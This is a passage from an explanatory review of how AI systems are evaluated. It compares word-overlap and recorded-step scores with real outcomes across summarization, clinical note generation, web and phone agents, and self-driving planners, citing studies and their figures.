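Comparisons between whole systems are more favourable to ROUGE. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) also used the BBC collection and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries. Systems built on pretrained language models did best on both automatic scores and human judgments of accuracy.

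### Answering questions from a summary

A reader may like an accurate summary and still not find what they need in it. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested this by having graduate students use summaries from eight systems, including BRIO, T0 and the same version of GPT-3. The students answered four questions about each of 100 news articles, chose topic labels for another 100, and rated how similar the two articles in each of 100 pairs were. Each student saw only one version of an article, either the full text or a summary, and the researchers kept the summaries to similar lengths.

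The table shows how ROUGE correlated with the students' performance across the eight systems.

| Task | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions written from the reference summary | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Answering questions written from the full article | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Choosing topic labels | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Rating the similarity of two articles | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The result in the first row is partly due to the study's design, because a summary that shares words with the reference is likely to contain answers taken from it. The second row is a fairer test, and ROUGE still predicts well which systems help people find facts. Its weak result on topic labels may mean little, since the students did almost equally well with every system's summaries. ROUGE failed more clearly on the similarity task, where it predicted the average squared error poorly even though that error was almost twice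 as large with the worst system as with the best. For single summaries, the correlations were much lower on all tasks.

GPT-3's summaries ranked second only to the human-written ones for choosing labels, but second to last among the eight systems for answering questions. Pu and colleagues attribute the low rank to GPT-3's general style, which leaves out details. Goyal and colleagues found that readers preferred GPT-3's summaries, but someone looking for a particular fact would have done better with BRIO's, which had higher ROUGE scores. Neither ROUGE nor the readers' votes could identify the best system for every purpose.

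### Correcting clinical notes

Some doctors now use software that drafts consultation notes from recordings. A draft saves time only if correcting it is faster than writing a note from scratch, so *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) proposed timing doctors as they correct drafts. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) did this on a larger scale in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*. Five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes for each. Software had written four of the notes, and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth. The practitioners did not know that any note was human-written.

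Evaluators took an average of 136 seconds to correct a generated note and 97 seconds to correct a human-written one. They found an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions in each generated note, compared with 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each human-written note.

The researchers then calculated how well automatic scores predicted correction time, using three references. The table gives Spearman's ρ, with signs set so that higher is better.

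| Score | Reference: the consulting doctor's note | Reference: the practitioner's own notes | Reference: the corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The first column is closest to normal practice, and there both versions of ROUGE did worse than counting the sentences in the draft, which had a correlation of 0.41. Even these figures may be too high, because the reference, the consulting doctor's note, was also one of the five notes being corrected and matches itself perfectly. The correlations in the last column are high because the practitioners made that reference by editing the draft, so the score can't be calculated until the work it is supposed to predict has been done.

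Levenshtein distance was the best predictor with all three references, although it doesn't measure meaning. Moramarco and colleagues suggest this is because it measures editing work. Researchers made the same argument for edit similarity in code, but it has better support here. The practitioners also marked errors that could have legal consequences as critical, but the published correlations count all errors equally, so they don't show whether any score detects the critical ones.

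Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) work at Suki AI, which makes note-writing software. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, they inserted one defect at a time into 40 reference notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of consultations, and compared each altered note with the original.

| Change to the note | Average fall in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Moving a sentence of the assessment or plan into the patient's history | 0.000 |
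| Giving the patient the wrong sex | 0.004 |
| Deleting a qualifying phrase | 0.007 |
| Inventing a normal examination finding | 0.016 |
| Rewriting the short reason for the visit as a narrative | 0.030 |
| Deleting 15% of the words at random | 0.081 |

A stylistic defect lowered ROUGE-1 more than any other inserted defect. An invented finding lowered the score only half as much, although it could lead another doctor to think that somebody had examined the patient. Language models that checked for one kind of defect at a time found a median of 95% of the inserted defects. They were much worse at finding real problems, and found only 13% of the cases where clinicians had marked text as being in the wrong place.

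The reference notes also had serious errors. Clinicians found unsupported statements in 32 of the 40 notes and missing facts in all 40. One note describes a left wrist examination for a patient who had come about pain in the right arm. A generated note with the correct side would overlap less with this reference. The exact counts are uncertain because the clinician who settled disputed cases could see the models' verdicts, and a second clinician agreed only moderately on which statements were unsupported.

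Doctors' satisfaction with a note was also a weak guide to its accuracy. Across 1,446 notes from real use, the correlation between the doctor's rating and the rate of defects the models found was −0.15. By the models' count, even top-rated notes left out about 21% of the relevant facts.

### Ranking whole systems and adding references

The best evidence for ROUGE comes from comparisons of whole systems with several references per article. Fabbri and colleagues used 11 references for each of their 100 articles and compared ROUGE's rankings of 16 systems with experts' rankings. For factual consistency with the article, Kendall's τ was 0.53 for ROUGE-1 and 0.71 for ROUGE-3. A τ of 0.71 means the two rankings put about 85% of system pairs in the same order. The correlations for ROUGE-1 were 0.52 for fluency, 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. ROUGE-L, the version many papers report, did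 worse on all four, with values between 0.07 and 0.26.

Copying may explain much of the agreement on consistency. The average length of the passages that a system copied from the article correlated with consistency at τ = 0.65, although this measure uses no reference. A system that copies long passages makes few factual errors and also tends to share long word sequences with references that stay close to the article. Fabbri and colleagues likewise suggest that ROUGE did well because most of the systems rephrased little. If so, the result does not apply to a system like GPT-3, which writes its own sentences.

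A ranking of 16 systems also includes many easy comparisons. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose scores differed by small amounts, as is common in practice. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments on these pairs was close to 0. A developer deciding whether a new version is slightly better than the last one is usually comparing systems this close in score.

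ROUGE ranks systems more consistently when it has more references. Casola and colleagues repeatedly ranked the same systems using different randomly chosen human references. With one reference per article, ROUGE's rankings often changed with the choice. When ROUGE counted only the best match for each summary, it needed between five and ten references on Fabbri and colleagues' articles to become about as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over the references worked better. The instability is understandable because human summaries of the same article differ so much that, scored against each other, their average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100.

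Extra references also improved the correlation with experts' ratings of single summaries from the older systems, but the gain was limited. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) tested ROUGE on 13 systems with one, five and ten references and described ROUGE's correlation with human judgment as weak.

### Summaries from newer models and of longer documents

When Casola and colleagues evaluated language models, adding references no longer improved the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings. Three trained students rated summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The correlations were weak or absent. The students rated Claude 3.5's summaries equal to or slightly above the human-written ones on all four criteria. Once a system writes as well as the people who wrote the references, matching their wording more closely no longer improves its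 summaries. Correlations also tend to fall when all the outputs are good, because their quality varies less. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models are unlikely to make word overlap more informative.

Evidence on long documents is harder to interpret. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic scores with human judgments on seven collections. On summaries of scientific papers, BLEU had a τ of −0.61 with accuracy, so summaries with more overlap tended to be less accurate. But this collection covers only 17 papers, and most of the systems are older models. The paper describes its evaluation as reference-free, which suggests that it measured overlap with the source document. This would help explain why its τ for ROUGE-L on Fabbri and colleagues' collection is 0.55, far above the values Fabbri and colleagues found using references.

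Nguyen and colleagues also collected ratings for summaries of 30 patents. Three of the six models copied long phrases, which gave them high ROUGE scores, but readers found their summaries unclear. Another model turned "RIBS", one patent's abbreviation for a method of radio synchronization, into "bribs coordination". Such a mistake affects only a few of the words that ROUGE counts in a long technical summary.

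Work on clinical notes in 2026 still uses similarity scores, but usually alongside other measures. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) averages seven similarity scores, three of them versions of ROUGE, and also has two language models rate each note for faithfulness, coverage and safety. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one score, but it cannot correct for a faulty reference, because all seven scores use the same reference. Of the 326 test cases, 66 come from ACI-bench, where Gupta and colleagues found many errors in the notes they checked.

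*ASCRIBE* (2026), on notes in Thai, keeps ROUGE-L and adds two checks by a language model:

Completeness = facts from the reference that the generated note contains ÷ all facts from the reference

Support = statements in the generated note that the transcript supports ÷ all statements in the generated note

A version of the first measure counts only the facts that matter most clinically, such as those that affect diagnosis or treatment. It still depends on the reference, so it cannot detect when a note omits a fact that the reference also omits. The second measure compares the note with what the doctor and patient said, so giving the wrong sex for the patient or inventing a finding counts as an error even if it hardly changes the wording. The results of both measures depend on which model does the checking. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*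 (2025) found that no single model's judgments matched human judgments best on all three of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

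## Web and phone agents: matching recorded actions against finishing the task

An agent that uses a website or a phone app can often get the same result through different pages, buttons or orders of steps. Many evaluations still compare its actions one by one with a recording of someone doing the task. A few research groups have also run such agents on live websites and apps, so their results can show whether the agents that match the recordings best also finish the most tasks.

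### How Mind2Web scores an agent

To build Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues paid online workers to propose tasks and carry them out in a browser, while a tool saved each page. An action consists of a page element, such as a button, link or text box, and one of three operations: clicking, typing or selecting an option. The average task takes 7.3 actions, and the average page has 1,135 elements.

To match a step, the agent must choose both the recorded element (or one the researchers treat as equivalent) and the recorded operation, with the right text or option. One wrong action fails the whole task, but the agent still goes on to the next recorded page.

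This rule can reject actions that differ harmlessly from the recorded ones. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a web agent that was not trained on Mind2Web. The agent lost credit for clicking on a text box before typing in it, as many people do, because the expected action in Mind2Web is to type immediately. It also lost credit for choosing an element nested deeper in the page's code that did the same thing as the recorded one. Deng and colleagues warn that their test can fail an agent for taking another valid path.

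### Two ways to rent a truck

Zheng and colleagues use the example of renting a truck at the lowest rate from a rental company's website, which has a button labelled "Find Your Truck". The other details in the table are invented. The table shows what happens when an agent enters the date before the city and can find the lowest price without sorting the list.

| Recorded page | Person's action | Agent's action | Match |
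|---|---|---|---|
| Empty search form | Type the city | Type the date | No |
| Form with the city filled in | Type the date | Type the date | Yes |
| Completed form | Click "Find Your Truck" | Click "Find Your Truck" | Yes |
| List of trucks | Sort by price | Click the cheapest truck | No |
| Sorted list of trucks | Click the cheapest truck | Click the cheapest truck | Yes |

On the live website, this agent would type the date and the city, click the button and choose the cheapest truck. It would get the same truck as the person, in four actions instead of five. On the recording, its step match rate is 60% and its score for the task is zero. It would fail even if the scoring rule allowed one mismatch per task.

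### Ninety tasks on recorded and live websites

Zheng and colleagues tested agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first on the recorded pages and then on the live websites. They updated the dates in tasks such as booking a flight and replaced tasks that no longer worked.

Two of the agents read the page's code. One used FLAN-T5-XL, a fairly small model trained on Mind2Web's recordings, and the other used GPT-4 with three worked examples. The third agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. It looked at a screenshot, described the next action in words and then picked the matching element from a list. In a fourth set-up, a person found the element that SeeAct had described, which tested its planning separately from its ability to locate elements.

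The table gives the share of whole tasks that succeeded, with the best live result first.

| Agent | Recorded, no mismatch allowed | Recorded, one mismatch allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with a person finding the element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

Among the three agents that worked without such help, FLAN-T5-XL came first on the recordings and last on the live websites. SeeAct beat GPT-4 both under the strict rule and on the live websites, so the ranking did not reverse completely.

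The percentages in the first column reflect too few tasks to rank the agents, since FLAN-T5-XL matched every step in four tasks, SeeAct in three and GPT-4 in one. The second column is better evidence, with FLAN-T5-XL succeeding on 22 tasks and the other two on 11 each. On the live websites, FLAN-T5-XL completed 8 tasks, GPT-4 12 and SeeAct 34. Chance could easily explain GPT-4's lead over FLAN-T5-XL, but not SeeAct's. A developer who relied on the recordings would have chosen FLAN-T5-XL, which completed about a quarter as many live tasks as SeeAct.

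The live results have weaknesses too. A person decided whether each run had succeeded. The researchers barred the agents from making final submissions, so some successes stopped short of an actual order or booking. They also closed pop-up advertisements by hand. SeeAct could press Enter and end its own run, two actions that the other agents lacked, and this may explain part of its lead.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores on recordings mainly to tasks that have several valid routes. Recordings also give an agent no chance to correct its own mistakes. In one example, GPT-4V noticed that a website had rejected a phone number because of its format and described how to fix it. This could not happen on a recorded page, where the history contains only the person's correct actions.

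FLAN-T5-XL's high rank on the recordings probably comes from its training. On new tasks from websites it had trained on, it matched 53.5% of steps, compared with 40.2% for SeeAct. Its lead was much smaller in subject areas absent from its training, where it matched 38.9% and SeeAct matched 36.8%. It may have learned how the familiar websites work, or only how the recorded workers tended to use them, and we can't tell which from the step match rate.

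### WebCanvas: scoring only the necessary steps

About a year after Mind2Web, *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison without a person grading each run. It marked "key nodes" in each task, which are states or actions that every valid route has to pass through. For example, one task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The agent has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort by popularity. It may filter and sort in either order, and it may arrive from the site's home page or a search engine. A program checks each key node, preferably from the page's address, because addresses change less often than page layouts.

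Pan and colleagues ran three agents on 40 tasks. One was MindAct, the agent from the Mind2Web paper, which uses a FLAN-T5 model trained on the recordings. The other two used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without that training.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Recorded tasks matched | Live key nodes reached | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 4 of 40 | 25.5% | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 2 of 40 | 41.1% | 4 of 40 |
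| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 1 of 40 | 35.4% | 4 of 40 |

MindAct fell from first in the offline ranking to last in the live one, but GPT-4 stayed ahead of GPT-3.5 on both step measures, so the ranking did not fully reverse, as Pan and colleagues say it did. The live task counts differ by only one task, so the evidence for MindAct's fall comes mostly from the key nodes.

The websites had also changed since MindAct's training. Of 780 Mind2Web tasks the researchers checked, 96 no longer worked on the live sites. MindAct may have done worse because it had learned outdated pages, because it had learned to imitate one route, or both. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, but either would matter to the agent's users.

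Key nodes are still a kind of reference, since a person decides in advance which steps are necessary. An agent that found a route nobody had thought of would be wrongly marked as failing. Key nodes also do not suit every task. Pan and colleagues dropped 142 of the 780 tasks because they were ambiguous or their key nodes were hard to define.

### Phone apps: higher success, same ranking

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *UItron* that phone agents ranked the same on recorded tasks as in live use. They recorded 109 tasks in popular Chinese apps, then ran agents live on the 86 tasks that didn't hit problems such as failed logins. GPT-4o judged whether each live run succeeded.

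| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Recorded tasks matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Small differences in step match rate become large differences in the share of tasks where every step matches. These tasks average five steps. If every task had exactly five and mismatches were independent, an agent that matched 77.4% of steps would match every step in 28% of tasks (0.774⁵), and one that matched 84.1% would do so in 42%. The actual figures are close to these.

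Zeng and colleagues credit the higher live success to error recovery, but the table supports this less than it appears to. In the live tests, they used versions of their own agents with additional reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), so only UI-TARS-1.5-7B's figures compare the same model. Removing 23 tasks may also have raised the live success rates. In the extreme case, if UI-TARS-1.5-7B had failed all 23 on the recordings, its offline success rate on the remaining 86 would be about 37%, nearly the same as its live rate.

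The agreement on ranking also covers only three agents, two of them from the same family. Other studies have found closer agreement between recorded and live scores, so a reversal like SeeAct's is not inevitable.

### Small models that outscored GPT-5.5

Researchers still publish tests based on recorded steps. In September 2026, Gan, Liang and colleagues introduced WebMRE in *Guides That Cause Actions*. It contains 541 tasks and 5,293 recorded steps. The tasks come from WebArena, a collection of self-hosted websites for testing agents that includes a shop, a forum and a map. An AI agent produced the reference steps instead of a person, and a checker confirmed that each recorded run completed its task.

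At every step, a model has to choose an action and write a "guide", a sentence telling the user what to do next. An action counts as a match if the output has the right format and the action has the same type and element as the recorded one and nearly the same text. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 382 of the tasks and tested them on the other 159. Depending on the training set-up, these models matched 40% to 43% of steps on average. Claude Opus 4.8 matched 26.1%, GPT-5.5 25.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 20.4%, all without training on the recordings. The small models also did better on every other offline measure, including how useful a panel of AI models rated their guides.

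The paper does not test any of these models interactively, so its results show that the small models are better at choosing the recorded next action on these websites, but not that they finish more tasks. Gan and colleagues call the small models' lead an expected result of training on the same kind of data and do not claim that the small models are more capable. But they suggest that their score separates models the way a live evaluation does.

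*MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives reason to doubt this. They used recordings from the same source to train Qwen3.5-9B, then ran it and several larger models on working copies of the websites. WebArena's programs checked most of the results, and a model judge compared the final answer with a reference in 29 of the 174 test tasks. The table shows both papers' results for the models that appear in both.

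| Model | Recorded steps matched, WebMRE | Live tasks completed, MAG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on recordings | 42.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.4% | 34.5% |

This is not a controlled comparison, because the researchers trained the small model separately for each paper, and the output formats and test sets differ somewhat. But these differences are unlikely to explain such wide gaps. The live figures also understate what the larger models can do, because the test limited them to 25 steps and used a low reasoning setting.

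MAG also suggests how a model can match many steps and still finish few tasks. Training on the recordings raised the share of Qwen3.5-9B's outputs in a valid format from 19% to 98%, but did not improve its success rate, which was 8.0% before and 6.9% after. The researchers found that the trained model had learned to declare tasks finished too early. On a recording, that mistake counts as one wrong step and the evaluation continues with the next page, but on a working website it ends the attempt. Further training that rewarded completed tasks, with successful GPT-5.5 runs as examples, raised the success rate to 13.2%.

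### The case for repeatable tests

Gan and colleagues chose recordings for WebMRE because live tests are hard to repeat. Logins expire, website content changes, and an AI judge may give a different verdict the next time. In their early live tests, the same commercial agent's scores on two installations of one benchmark differed by up to 20 percentage points. They wanted to know whether training a model to write guides also improves its actions, and they found average gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points, which such noisy live tests could not have detected. WebMRE gives the same model the same score every time and takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

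Recordings also allow experiments that need the page to stay the same. The researchers made a model begin its answer with a guide they had chosen and then complete the action. The model matched the recorded action on 42.2% of steps with its own guide, 68.4% with the reference guide, and 5.5% with a guide from a different step. Since only the guide changed, this is good evidence that the model's actions depend on the guide.

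Careful preparation can make the results of live tests more consistent. For MAG, the researchers reset the websites and renewed every login before each round of tests, and the same trained model completed 12 tasks in one run and 11 in the other. This is only one model with a low success rate, so stronger agents may vary more. Pan and colleagues ran six models three times each on public websites, which researchers cannot reset, and the success rates had standard deviations of 1.1 to 4.0 points. That is too much variation to detect a one-point gain reliably, but it is small compared with SeeAct's 29-point lead over FLAN-T5-XL.

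A test that gives the same score every time also repeats any errors in its references. In WebMRE's source data, the instruction for the first step is to click "Reports", but the recorded element was "Pending Reviews" because a program had matched the click to the wrong part of the page. Gan and colleagues had three AI models examine 465 suspicious steps. The models confirmed the recorded element in only 54 cases, replaced it in 225, found no suitable element on the list in 128 and disagreed on the other 58.

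Even with these labels corrected, a step can be marked wrong because it takes a different route from the reference. In one WebMRE task, the reference action is to scroll down to a product's reviews, so a model that clicked the link labelled "12 Reviews" was marked wrong.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets and recommended that researchers compare agents by task success rate, measured in a standard way. Gan and colleagues likewise say that their offline scores complement live evaluation and do not replace it.

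## Driving planners: distance from a human's path against safe driving

Researchers test a self-driving car's planner in the same two ways as web agents. The planner takes in what the car's sensors detect and outputs a path, usually a list of positions for the next few seconds. Offline evaluation, called open-loop evaluation in driving, compares this path with the one a human drove in a recording. In interactive evaluation, called closed-loop evaluation, the planner steers a simulated car, and its choices affect the situations it faces next. Most studies treat the simulator's result as the outcome, although it is itself a proxy for safety on real roads.

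The usual open-loop score is the average displacement error, where lower is better:

Average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) ÷ T

Here d₁ to d_T are the distances between the planned position and the human's position at T moments.

In an invented example, a human driver passes a parked car with a gap of 0.4 metres. Plan A stays near the human's path but comes 0.5 metres closer to the parked car while passing and scrapes it. Plan B moves well into the empty neighbouring lane and passes safely.

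| Distance from the human's position | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, hits the car | 0.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| Plan B, safe | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m | 1.8 m | 1.6 m | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |

Plan A's error is one sixth of Plan B's. If Plan A had strayed by the same distances but away from the parked car, it would have had the same error and been safe.

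### Steering error and completed trips

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator. The reference driver was a program that knew the exact map and the position of every car, and it also controlled the models' speed. The researchers compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with its success on 25 trips. The table shows how strongly the two were correlated in a town the models had not seen.

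| Measure of steering error | Recorded data | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice between left, straight and right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Error above a set fraction of the correct angle | Front camera | 0.64 |

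Changing the data helped most. The disturbances pushed the car off course, so the recordings included recoveries. The two extra cameras, one pointed 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right, showed roughly what a model would see after turning the wrong way. Giving more weight to errors at high speed did not help.

Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first model typically crashed because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and one such mistake hardly changes an average over thousands of images. In 12 comparisons of two to four models, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver six times, and random choice would have picked the best driver about five times. Choosing by the last measure in the table picked the best driver ten times.

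The improved measures tracked outcomes less closely on harder drives. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one planner on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. It scored each drive by the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The left-straight-right measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with this driving score, and the last measure had 0.56. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. That figure may be too high, because the researchers tuned the formula's weights and created some of the variants by randomly switching off parts of the network.

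### Planners that cannot see the road

Much research on camera-based planners used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner, which they call an "impractical toy", that receives only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average distance from the human driver's path was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the most accurate camera-based planner in the comparison. It collided slightly more often than VAD (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three cases in 4,819.

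Two inputs taken from the human's driving helped this planner: the recent positions, and the command, which depended on where the human went in the next three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recent positions but kept the command. They also counted how often a planned path hit the edge of the road.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Average error | Collisions | Hits the road's edge |
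|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP, the planner without cameras, has the lowest average error but leaves the road more often than the two camera-based planners. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so a planner can achieve a low error by continuing its current motion. VAD had apparently learned to do much the same. Replacing all its camera images with blank ones raised its error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, but halving the speed it was given raised the error to 3.19 metres.

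*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, a 2024 paper on a camera-based planner, argues that open-loop evaluation is still meaningful and that the problem lies in the test data and measures. The nuScenes results are consistent with this view, since a different measure changed the ranking. But they include no closed-loop tests, so they cannot show which planner drives best.

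### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Planners in nuPlan receive an exact map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The open-loop score measures how closely the plan matches the human driver's position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort over 15 seconds, and usually falls to zero if the planner is at fault in a collision. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table gives the results on 1,118 scenarios.

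| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, from the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Follows the lane and keeps its distance by a fixed formula | 38 | 77 |

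Across these six planners, Spearman's ρ between the two scores is −0.77. In one scenario, IDM took a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop score. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until it drove off the road.

Changing a single planner also moved the scores in opposite directions. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration by 90% raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowered its closed-loop score from 77 to 54. Dauner and colleagues then raised PDM-Closed's open-loop score from 42 to 84 while its closed-loop score stayed at 92. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so they left those unchanged and used a learned model to make the rest more like a human's path.

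The simulator may favour rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's creators, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic also follows IDM. This cannot be the main reason for IDM's lead, since IDM scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. PDM-Closed has a clearer advantage, because it chooses plans with a formula very similar to nuPlan's closed-loop score.

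### Short simulations from recorded scenes

Full simulation is slow, and realistic camera images are hard to generate for every place a planner might drive. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise. The planner sees real images once and commits to a four-second path. A program then simulates the car following that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score:

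PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is progress as a share of an estimated safe maximum, TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time margin to others, and C measures comfort. In the parked-car example, Plan A scores 0. If Plan B makes 90% of the possible progress and scores 1 on every other measure, its total is (4.5 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 0.96.

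NAVSIM also leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, a planner without cameras scored 65.6 out of 100, camera-based planners about 84, and the human drivers 94.8. Changing the scenes and the measure therefore largely fixed the problem found on nuScenes, even though the test is still open-loop.

A four-second path cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage, now part of NAVSIM v2. Before any test, a program reconstructs each scene in 3D and renders images from about a dozen positions around the point the human reached after four seconds. The planner has to plan from each of these positions too. The positions closest to where its first path ended count most:

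Final score = first-stage score × weighted average of the second-stage scores

Weight of a position = e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²), divided by the sum of these values over all positions

Here d is the distance from the end of the first path, and σ² is 0.1.

The second stage is much harder. LTF, a camera-based planner, scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images and 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, but only 44.2 on the second-stage images. Rendering therefore accounts for little of the drop, most of which probably came from having to plan away from the human's path.

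### How well short simulations predict long ones

Cao and colleagues compared their score with eight-second closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. Pearson's r was 0.89 with two stages and 0.83 with one, while displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop result. The two-stage test runs the planner 13 times per scene, compared with 80 times in the full simulation. The correlation is high partly because the PDM score is modelled on nuPlan's closed-loop score. All 83 planners also used exact maps and positions, so the comparison does not show how well the test works for planners that drive from camera images.

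Comparing results with a different simulator gives more independent evidence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short CARLA routes. Spearman's ρ between the PDM score and the driving score was 0.90, but fell to 0.60 among the five planners with the highest PDM scores. For displacement error, the paper reports a ρ of −0.36 across seven planners, but its table gives about −0.14. Both values are too weak to be useful with so few planners.

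SafeDrive ranked third of the eight on NAVSIM, with the best collision record, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to overcautious driving, which they say incurred penalties for slowness. This explanation is doubtful because the version of the driving score they used leaves out slowness penalties, and in their results two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM did better on Bench2Drive.

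Open-loop error can be informative when the planners differ only in scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained models of one design with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. Both displacement error and the number of failures in 30-second simulations fell as training compute increased. However, the researchers also counted a run as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so their closed-loop measure partly depends on similarity to the human.

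### Closed-loop tests with realistic images

Newer simulators such as HUGSIM and AlpaSim reconstruct real scenes and render each image from wherever the planner has driven. NAVSIM v2 instead renders its images in advance, so a planner never sees a view that its own plan produced (*LaWanle*, 2026). *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an entry in an AlpaSim competition, reports that near-human NAVSIM scores reflect closed-loop ability "only weakly".

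These simulators also reveal faults that comparing positions can miss. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a path may be close to the human's and still be hard for the car's controller to follow. Its method for making paths easier to follow won a HUGSIM competition.

Another approach is to accept more than one good path. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo collection of rare and difficult situations, trained raters graded three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A safe path unlike the human's can earn a high grade, though the grade is still an opinion, since nobody drove the path.

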